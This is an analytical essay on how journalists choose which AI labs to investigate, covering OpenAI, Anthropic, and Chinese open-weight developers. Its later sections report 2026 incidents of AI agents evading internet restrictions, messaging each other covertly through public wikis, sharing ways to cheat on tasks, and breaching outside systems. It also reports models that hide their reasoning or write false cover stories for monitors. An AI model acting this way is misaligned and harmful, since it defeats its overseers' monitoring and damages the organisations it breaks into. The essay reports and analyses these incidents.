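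The best evidence on how journalists choose companies to investigate comes from research on accounting fraud. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) found that the press favours companies and frauds that will interest many readers, and cases that are "lower cost to identify and investigate". OpenAI is an attractive subject for journalists on both criteria.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that coverage of AI on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites rose tenfold in the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Many readers first encountered modern AI through ChatGPT, so a story about OpenAI needed less explanation than one about a lab they had never heard of.

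The same companies were prominent outside the English-speaking world. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) analysed 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024. ChatGPT was named most often (2,922 mentions), followed by OpenAI (2,536) and Google (2,465). Anthropic was not in the top 20. The study also found correlations above 0.9 between how often American and Brazilian news mentioned AI and how often people searched for it on Google. Editors respond to what readers look for, and readers search for what they have seen in the news, so early fame can sustain itself.

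Brazilian outlets also tended to publish more about AI on the same days, in response to the same events. Altman's firing produced a group of 143 articles, many of which repeated events that earlier ones had described. A story like this can greatly increase coverage while only a few reporters find anything new.

**Former staff.** Employees are often better placed than regulators to uncover wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that employees revealed 19% of reported frauds at large American companies, the media 14%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 6%. OpenAI has an unusually large group of former employees who know its early history, and since May 2024 most of them have been free to criticise it. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it probably has fewer former employees.

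Internal conflict attracts coverage because people on both sides want reporters to hear their version, and each side can expose mistakes in the other's. The fight over Altman also produced documents, such as Sutskever's memo to the directors. At Google and Meta, the founders' voting shares make such a contest for control much less likely, so reporters covering those companies have had no equivalent memo to find. When a company's managers agree, fewer people will call a journalist, whether the company is well run or its staff have all overlooked the same problem.

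**Court documents.** Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath and made much of the evidence public. The Information reported that he lost in May 2026 because the jury found he had sued too late, but reporters can still use the testimony. Doing so costs them little because the lawyers have already done the searching. Since Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and chose to sue OpenAI, the case produced far more evidence about OpenAI than about xAI.

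Reporters on corporate fraud rely heavily on lawsuits and financial analysts' work. *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007) reports Miller's figures. Of 263 frauds the SEC confirmed between 1987 and 2002, the press reported 75 before any official announcement. In most of those 75, journalists relayed what financial analysts had written or a lawsuit had revealed. Only about 10% of the 263 cases involved original reporting from largely non-public sources.

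Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when reporters published new information, but hardly moved when reporters repeated what was already public. By the same logic, ten more articles about Sutskever's deposition add much less to public knowledge than the first one.

### The price of a long investigation

A long investigation can cost as much as several years of a reporter's salary and still produce nothing. In 2009 the editor of The New York Times Magazine estimated that a joint investigation with the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica in New Orleans had cost about $400,000. A typical cover story cost around $40,000. Two years of a staff writer's time came to $200,000, according to Mother Jones' *Cost of the NYT Magazine NOLA Story Broken Down* (2009).

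At that rate of $100,000 a year per reporter, the year and a half Farrow and Marantz spent on their New Yorker article would have cost about $300,000 in reporting time. That assumes both worked on nothing else, which is unlikely, but it leaves out editors, lawyers, fact-checkers and 17 years of inflation.

The economist James Hamilton examined who benefits from this spending in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). One of his cases is a 2008 Raleigh News & Observer series on North Carolina's probation system, which found that 580 people on probation had been convicted of killing someone since 2000. The series took six months and cost $216,500. Hamilton estimated in CJR that each dollar spent on it produced $287 in public benefits in the first full year of reform. But only 6% of the state's households paid for the printed newspaper, so most of the people who benefited did not help fund the work.

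Another case is The Washington Post's investigation of police shootings, which began when a database specialist at the paper noticed a gap in an FBI report (Nieman Reports). Hamilton credited the reforms that followed with saving eight lives in a year. FuJo's *Investigative Journalists As Democracy's Detectives* shows that he valued each life at $9.2 million, the figure regulators use, for a total benefit of $73.6 million. Subtracting $4.2 million for police training and dividing by the $487,000 cost of the reporting gives a net benefit of just over $140 for every dollar spent. Hamilton told the American Press Institute that newspapers cannot collect most of this benefit, because it goes to people who may never subscribe. They therefore investigate less than would be best for the public, and have good reason to choose subjects their readers already care about.

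A made-up example shows what this means for AI labs. An editor can spend $200,000 on one investigation. There is a 60% chance of a publishable story about OpenAI, since there are former staff to call and court files to read, and it would be worth $400,000 to the newspaper in subscriptions and prestige. A little-known lab offers a 30% chance of a story worth $150,000. The newspaper's expected gain or loss is:

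OpenAI: 0.60 × $400,000 − $200,000 = $40,000

Little-known lab: 0.30 × $150,000 − $200,000 = −$155,000

The editor chooses OpenAI. Suppose either story would be worth $20 million to the public. The expected public benefit is then $12 million for OpenAI and $6 million for the other lab, so both investigations would be worth far more than they cost. But other newspapers are also looking at OpenAI, and if there is a 75% chance that one of them would soon publish the same story anyway, this newspaper adds only a quarter of the $12 million, or $3 million. On these numbers, investigating the little-known lab would do twice as much good but lose the newspaper money.

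Reporters' experience with OpenAI makes the imbalance worse. A reporter who has learned how OpenAI's nonprofit controls its business can use that knowledge in the next story, and unhappy employees tend to approach journalists who have written about their company before. Piper had covered OpenAI for six years when she exposed the exit agreements. A reporter starting on another lab has to build that knowledge and those contacts from scratch, though an outside body such as a fellowship programme can help pay for the work.

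Newsrooms also have few people who could make the switch. Hernandes and Corsi point out that specialist reporters are rare because they are expensive. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,098 AI articles published by four American and British outlets over 11 years. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of them. Miller found a similar pattern in fraud reporting. The San Francisco Chronicle reported six frauds before the SEC did, and the columnist Herb Greenberg wrote five of those stories. When so few people do the work, one reporter's decision to follow a company can noticeably change how much the public learns about it.

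### How well does the research on fraud fit AI labs?

Miller could count the confirmed frauds that reporters had missed because fraud has a legal definition and the SEC eventually confirms some cases. No regulator publishes a comparable list of AI labs that neglected safety or misled their boards, so nobody can calculate what proportion of such cases the press has found. Even the list of frauds is incomplete. As CJR noted, the SEC may publicise mainly serious or prominent cases, and nobody knows how many frauds both it and the press missed.

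Reporters also have different leads. Publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba must publish accounts, which professional analysts study for signs of trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic were private during most of the reporting on them, so reporters had no quarterly accounts to check. That probably made former employees and lawsuits more important than they were in Miller's cases. If OpenAI goes public, its filings will make some financial stories easier to find, but they are unlikely to reveal much about how it tests its models.

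Reputation may also work differently in AI reporting than in fraud reporting. In the version of their paper published in 2010, Dyck and colleagues concluded that exposing fraud generally does little for a person's reputation, except for journalists who work on large cases. An AI story can build a journalist's reputation even if no one broke the law, as Piper's reporting on the exit agreements did. This gives reporters even more reason to choose a famous company, because they can attract attention without finding a crime there.

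Hamilton's examples are further from the subject. He studied public agencies and advised reporters to pursue government records, but private AI companies do not have to answer public-records requests for their internal documents. His figures also come from investigations that succeeded, so they overstate the return on an average one, which may end without a story. He could count deaths before and after a police force changed its rules, but nobody knows how much harm a better exit agreement or a slower product launch prevents.

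Researchers also cannot separate these causes statistically, because there are only about a dozen major AI labs. Miller could try to do so with hundreds of fraud cases. All of the causes apply to OpenAI, and any one might explain much of the attention it gets. Anthropic's rise suggests that a public conflict can quickly increase coverage of a company, but investigations take longer, and some that reporters began in early 2026 may not have appeared yet.

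## How does reporting on smaller and less-watched developers compare?

Article counts cannot show whether reporters would have found as much at other labs if they had looked as hard as they did at OpenAI. The fairest comparison is between two labs that shared a practice: Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked some staff to sign secret agreements not to criticise the company. Anthropic's use of these agreements came to light through a forum comment rather than a newspaper report.

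### Anthropic's hidden agreements

In mid-2024, several weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit terms, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, alleged there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that nondisclosure clauses stopped them from mentioning these agreements. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity. Habryka gave his own name but said his information was private, so others could not at first check the claim.

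Anthropic soon confirmed much of it. Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the same forum (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. Former staff could now say that they had signed such terms, and the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

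McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden it. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, confirmed under his own name that he had signed a concealed agreement with explicit secrecy terms. McCandlish then wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He added that Anthropic would keep to mutual agreements, an exception OpenAI had also made.

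Anthropic put much less pressure on departing staff than OpenAI did, because those who refused its terms gave up severance pay, while OpenAI's staff risked losing equity they had already earned. Companies tend to offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so many former Anthropic employees may never have seen the clause. One who left in June 2023 said that Anthropic had not offered him such an agreement. But those who did sign could not disclose the clause either, so the effect on public debate was much the same.

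Little press coverage seems to have followed. By contrast, less than two weeks after Vox's first article, Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's agreements as part of "a whirlwind of recent scandals". Reporters had less material on Anthropic. Nobody had published the contract, and no executive had denied knowing about a document that carried his signature. Anthropic had also begun to change its paperwork before Habryka wrote about it, though it had not told the public. One commenter on the forum argued that it should have done so when the news about OpenAI broke.

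Anthropic has since promised that any non-disparagement clause it offers will leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The promise appears in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing the risks of its models. The company could still pay for silence on other subjects, such as how managers treat their staff, and a former employee would have to judge whether a particular criticism counted as a safety concern.

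### Reporting on Anthropic in 2026

Two years later, Anthropic's staff were talking to reporters much more. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a post on X that received more than 115 million views. He warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) interviewed him for Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

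Coxon did not report any wrongdoing, though the headline called him a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so in future. He no longer had a financial reason to praise Anthropic, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, was the most substantial investigation of Anthropic that year. It drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false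 "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Reuters normally wants two or three anonymous sources for a story, so two dozen is a lot. But some worked at one of the two companies, some at the other and some at neither, so readers can't tell how many were describing Anthropic. The article quoted no internal test results or messages. Anthropic's response supported part of its reporting. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

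The next day, Mills (2026) published a more contentious story, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. It reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (systems that far surpass human intelligence). Its evidence about staff views came from an unstated number of "people familiar with internal discussions". They described a consensus "among some employees", which could mean anything from a dozen people to half the company.

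Much of the other evidence was already public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told The New York Times in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An old product slide that emerged in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but the slide is poor evidence of what employees believed in 2026. Several of the critics Mills quoted by name worked for Meta or OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic.

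Within hours, Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting. Amodei also had investors to consider, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before. The share price fell below its first-day level that Wednesday (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

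Amodei's denial addressed the headline, which referred to "surrendering human free will", more than the claim about his employees. His account of his own beliefs does not tell readers what his staff think. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. That article appeared in Singapore less than a day after the Axios story. Habryka's 2024 comment revealed a contract practice that the company later admitted in large part, but it spread much less widely than this dispute about opinions.

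### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Some of what the public knows about xAI came from its product or its own executives. The stories that Finke and Casper collected include a blog post about how Grok, xAI's chatbot, consulted Elon Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Finke and Casper also cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, the company's head of engineering, about a change to Grok's standing instructions. The change was meant to exclude sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

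Outsiders can investigate a public chatbot's behaviour by testing it, even when nobody inside the company will talk. But a test of Grok cannot show who ordered a change or whether anyone objected. To find that out, a reporter still needs a witness or an internal document.

A company's own chatbot is a poor substitute for news coverage of its record. Finke and Casper measured how much more favourably each company's models discussed its own controversies, on a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the maximum possible). The figure was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek, whose models were the most biased, also had far fewer news items than Anthropic and OpenAI, so a sceptical user would find less journalism to check their chatbots' answers against.

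The news counts for Google and Meta cover their whole businesses, so they are a poor measure of how closely reporters follow their AI work, including Google's lab, Google DeepMind. Researchers have resigned from Google over safety, according to Mills, who presumed that their shares had already vested. Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, so reporters can sometimes get documents out of a company of that size.

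### Mistral

Finke and Casper's news sample included 28 scored items on Mistral, a mid-sized developer based in Paris. These items had an average reputational risk of 0.5 out of 10, or about 14 points in total. A damaging investigation might score 7, so the sample could contain at most two of Mistral.

This could mean Mistral has done little wrong, or that no reporter in the sample looked closely. French newspapers are more likely to have sources at Mistral, and their investigations could easily be missing from an English-language sample.

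### Widely used models with little coverage

Makers of open-weight models publish the numerical values that determine how a model works, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Many of the most popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). One measure of their popularity is the token count from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

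Finke and Casper began with 17 companies that had ranked among OpenRouter's nine most-used providers at some point between April 2025 and April 2026. They removed four that offered too few models for their experiment and compared the news coverage of the other 13. Xiaomi, Nous Research and Arcee fell outside the top ten for coverage, and Mistral, Z.ai and Moonshot made the top ten but still had too little to be included. Six of the 13 therefore dropped out because journalists and Hacker News users had paid them so little attention.

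OpenAI had about 60 times as many items as Moonshot over the two years (775 against 13). Yet in late February 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 were each processing more than 600 billion tokens a week on OpenRouter, according to CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026). CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster with a reason to promote such news, but it took the figures from OpenRouter's rankings. By July, Chinese models held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

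| Company | Position on OpenRouter in 2026 | News items, April 2024 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One model second in late February, with about 997 billion tokens a week | 755 |
| DeepSeek | One model third in late February, with about 798 billion; in the top five in July | 99 |
| Z.ai | One model above 600 billion in late February; in the top five in July | 14 |
| Moonshot AI | One model above 600 billion in late February | 13 |
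| Xiaomi | In the top five in July | Too few to make the top ten |
| MiniMax | One model first in late February, with about 1.7 trillion; in the top five in July | Not on the researchers' list |

The news count ended in April, so it leaves out any coverage that followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. It also counts all coverage, not just investigations, so a company with 13 items could have had one excellent investigation while another with 99 had none.

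### Is the thin coverage proportionate?

A company's models can be heavily used on OpenRouter without reaching many people. OpenRouter warns that its rankings cover only traffic through its service, and that tokens don't measure the number of users or spending. The figures exclude ordinary ChatGPT users. Price also affects use. In another 2026 OpenRouter ranking, the second-place model, made by the Chinese company StepFun, was free.

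A small number of heavy users can also produce an enormous total. Suppose a programmer runs an AI agent that gets through 5 million tokens a day, or 35 million a week. The 1.7 trillion weekly tokens that put MiniMax first in February would then need only about 49,000 such programmers:

1,700,000,000,000 ÷ 35,000,000 ≈ 48,600

The figure of 5 million is invented, but it shows why an editor might reasonably consider the top entry in this table less important to the public than ChatGPT.

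Smaller developers may also warrant less coverage because they pose less danger. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If the most capable systems pose the greatest risks, a press with only a few specialist reporters should concentrate on the companies that build them. This is easier in a concentrated industry, because a reporter can get to know the staff and legal structure of two or three companies but not of twenty.

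The opposite view is that journalists have left a serious gap. Open-weight models can spread far beyond their makers' customers, and a company that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Axios reported that businesses were moving to cheaper Chinese models even before Kimi K3 appeared. Many people may therefore depend on a model without having heard of the company that trained it, and such companies have little reason to expect scrutiny from reporters.

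Such companies are also hard to report on. A journalist investigating Moonshot or Z.ai would need to read Chinese and find people in China willing to talk, and employees there may risk more than their jobs by speaking to the foreign press. Young companies also have few former employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggests that OpenAI has hundreds, and a reporter needs only a few of them to talk.

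Anthropic's history gives some support to this second view. In mid-2024 it was already a leading lab, based in San Francisco, with former staff who wrote in English on public forums, but its secret agreements came out only because Habryka had private sources and decided to write about them. If reporters could miss those agreements at Anthropic, the absence of similar stories about Z.ai is very weak evidence that Z.ai has nothing to hide. But Anthropic's practice was much less coercive than OpenAI's, so the case does not show that reporters had picked the wrong company.

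The first view seems convincing as an explanation of why OpenAI gets more coverage than Moonshot, but less so as a defence of a 60-to-1 ratio. Far more people use OpenAI's products directly, and it has more powerful models in development. That justifies a large difference in attention, but it hardly justifies some of the most-used developers receiving about one news item every two months.

### What evidence would settle the question?

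Researchers would need better figures on how many people rely on each company's models to judge whether the difference in coverage is reasonable. Those figures would have to include use of copies that businesses run on their own computers, which OpenRouter cannot track. If Moonshot had a sixtieth of OpenAI's users, the difference would look much more reasonable.

Records of harm would be more informative. If investigators traced 40 serious incidents in a year to OpenAI's models and 10 to Moonshot's, OpenAI would have four times as many incidents but 60 times as much coverage, which would suggest that Moonshot deserved more attention. Such a count would reproduce the bias in the news unless investigators looked equally hard at every company. Running the same safety tests on every widely used model would avoid part of that problem.

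Someone should also search the French and Chinese press for original investigations of Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai. If local reporters have uncovered a good deal, English-speaking readers mainly need translations. Otherwise, the next step would be to pay reporters who know the language to spend six months on each company, and to give others the same time and money for new investigations of OpenAI. Reporters covering the smaller companies would start with fewer contacts, so finding little in six months would not clear those companies. But if their findings were as serious as those from OpenAI, it would be hard to argue that the smaller companies had received little coverage because there was little to report.

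## What do reporters miss at the labs they watch most closely?

Even at OpenAI, where reporters have looked hardest, some important events stayed secret for months or years. The reporting delay is the time between an event inside a company and the first public account of it.

### How long did the news take?

| Event at OpenAI | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
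| Contract terms put leavers' vested equity at risk | In place since 2019 | 17 May 2024 | Kelsey Piper at Vox | About 5 years |
| A hacker got into the staff messaging system | Early 2023 | 4 July 2024 | The New York Times | 15 to 18 months |
| OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker | June 2025 | February 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | About 8 months |
| AI agents took over a German wiki | From 24 May 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Independent researchers | About 15 weeks |
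| AI agents broke into an Australian health-data portal | June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister | About 3 months |
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 5 days |

Some of the starting dates are approximate. Jason Kwon gave only a year for the equity provision, so its delay could be anywhere from 4.4 to 5.4 years. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page uses 24 May as the starting date for the wiki. Willison's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* gives the same date, but also lists test edits on another wiki on 11 May.

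The Times reported that the 2023 hacker had taken details from staff discussions about OpenAI's technology but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had since dismissed, alluded to the incident on a podcast about a month before the Times published the details.

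The delays in the table get shorter over time, but this does not show that OpenAI became more open or that reporters got faster. An event from June 2026 that takes five years to come out cannot be in the table yet. Suppose that four secrets from any given year always emerge after 3, 12, 36 and 60 months. By December 2026 all four from 2019 would be public, with an average delay of about 28 months:

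(3 + 12 + 36 + 60) ÷ 4 = 27.75

Only the first of four secrets from June 2026 would be public, so the average delay before disclosure for that year would be 3 months, although the company had been equally secretive in both years.

The table also leaves out anything that has never emerged, and its cases favour events that outsiders revealed. OpenAI was not the first to publish any of these six, but it has disclosed other incidents itself. The table therefore shows that delays of months or years happen at the most closely watched lab, but not how common they are or whether another lab would do better.

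Reporting can also be delayed because a company is slow to notice what has happened, because it knows and keeps quiet, or both. Incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents in 2026 included examples of both failures.

### What OpenAI knew about its agents

An AI agent carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing got around the limits on their internet access. Some left messages for one another on outside websites, and others broke into outside computer systems.

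In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were, and testing resumed after repairs. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected the two events on 20 July and admitted its role the next day.

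Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI waited until five days after Hugging Face's announcement. By OpenAI's account, it didn't know for four of those days that its agents were responsible. If so, those four days reflect a failure to notice rather than secrecy, but OpenAI is the only source for the dates. The observations from late May did not attract wide attention until OpenAI published its account on 26 August, prompting headlines such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

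**The German wiki.** Nine days later, Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026). Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, had been searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. In late August they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a wiki for German-speaking programmers. Agents had used it to share ways of cheating on their tasks and avoiding OpenAI's restrictions. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

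The wiki's moderator, who began clearing up the posts as spam on 2 June, was probably the first outsider to notice. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before the story and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation "false". The company could not respond to the report's details before publication because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report.

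OpenAI has not said when it found out about the activity, but it may have known for longer than a few weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI. Willison dates the stop to 22 June, more than ten weeks before the story. But an engineer could have ended a test that was going wrong without telling any executive, and another burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July.

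Anyone can check what the agents posted, because the wiki's edit history is public and the researchers gave their names and released their data. The evidence of what OpenAI's officials knew is weaker, because it comes only from anonymous sources. Willison doubted that the company would try to cover up something that was on the open web. But hardly anyone visited the site, and the posts had been there for three months before anyone outside OpenAI is known to have recognised what they were.

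OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to cases it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed a European code that sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for other serious harm. The article concedes that a dormant wiki full of messages fits neither category well. Reports under the code go to regulators, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public learning of the episode.

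After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

Satter and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that within five days of the first story, six individuals or groups of investigators had found more than ten other sites with similar messages. One researcher counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim. The man who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites said OpenAI had not contacted him.

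The overlap between two such lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they tag one catch, release it and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If 12 sites appeared on both lists (an invented figure), the two groups would have found 29 different sites, and the estimated total would be:

18 × 23 ÷ 12 = 34.5

About five or six sites would still be missing. The true number would probably be higher, because many investigators searched for the same text that agents had left on the German wiki and would have missed any site that lacked it.

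OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September, along with six reports of unexpected model behaviour from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Eight days later, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) covered outside research that had found further undisclosed cases. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Outsiders had found enough cases to establish a pattern, but they could not determine its full extent without OpenAI's own records.

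OpenAI learned in mid-August that agents had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It emailed a general government inbox on 10 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public on 23 September, five or six weeks after OpenAI found out. OpenAI later apologised, saying it had waited because it wanted to give a full account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

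Anthropic disclosed in July that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations. Smalley and Greig noted that it had not named the organisations by late September.

### What outside evaluators could see

OpenAI let three outside researchers from AI safety nonprofits, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report was 37.

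OpenAI set the terms of METR's review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what was out of scope: the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had investigated the problem and planned to fix it. The researchers could not have learned from this review what executives knew about the wiki.

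The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter that OpenAI had allowed access to only one week of data. According to METR's report, the agreed period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records that the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, though the researchers' private version had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report.

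David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that evaluators need to stay in OpenAI's "good graces" to keep their access. METR partly conceded this, writing that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its editing decisions. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions and twice inviting the team back. METR's account of how the agents behaved in July is strong evidence, since the team read original records that no reporter has seen. But the account does not cover OpenAI's own conduct, which reporters most wanted to know about.

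### Why contracts come out more easily than test results

A contract is short enough for a lawyer to explain within a day, but METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long agent records and more than 70,000 messages and files. It had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it called "often-unreliable". It used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, about what The New York Times Magazine's New Orleans investigation cost in total in 2009. Even a newsroom that obtained the same records would struggle to pay for the analysis.

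Contracts also have more potential sources. Perhaps 500 people had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, while only 20 might know about a particular security flaw. If each of them had a 1% chance of telling a reporter in a given year, and all decided independently, the chances that at least one would talk are:

Exit agreement: 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

Security flaw: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The calculation ignores the influence people have on one another, and its 1% is invented. The 2023 breach shows another limit, because OpenAI told its whole staff and the story still took more than a year to emerge. Employees may be much less willing to discuss security than a contract they resent. Publishing a flaw can help attackers, and the details are often trade secrets that staff have promised to protect. OpenAI's firings of October 2026 will probably make employees more careful.

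Quarrels such as the one over Altman reach the press because both sides want to tell their story, but a disappointing test result may not create opposing sides who want to talk. Even when someone leaks the result, reporters usually can't repeat the test because they don't have the model. Reuters had that problem with Q* in 2023.

### Reporting on testing time

Some reporters have nevertheless learned about the technical work by asking how long it took. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

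In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, and said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week for the forthcoming o3 model. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Days later METR said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

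Reporters could establish how long testers were given because people can remember and understand a deadline without special knowledge. Some of the testers also worked outside OpenAI, which gave reporters more people to ask. But the time spent on testing doesn't show how much the tests found. An automated test might find in three days what people once found in three months, or it might miss it, and neither newspaper had the results needed to tell which had happened.

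The Information's September 2026 story about the technique behind Astra, which Forlini mentions, was more technical, but it could be checked against OpenAI's own evaluations, which found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The evaluations support the concern about monitoring, but not necessarily the claim that this technique caused the decline.

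## Do money and pressure shape what gets reported?

Newsrooms can also miss a story because they would rather not pursue it. OpenAI pays the owners of many outlets that investigate it, and donors worried about AI risk pay some of the reporters who cover the company. There is good evidence of both arrangements, and of some direct pressure on critics, but very little evidence that the payments or the pressure have changed what newsrooms publish.

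### What OpenAI pays publishers

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, for example to train models or answer users' questions. In May 2024 OpenAI signed one with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, for a reported $250 million over five years. On 29 May it announced deals with Vox Media and The Atlantic, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. The Financial Times, Le Monde and Axel Springer have deals too. The marketing-software company BuzzStream also lists Time, The Washington Post and Condé Nast, the owner of The New Yorker and Vanity Fair, among OpenAI's partners. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) estimates that AI companies had signed about 280 content deals of all kinds by April 2026.

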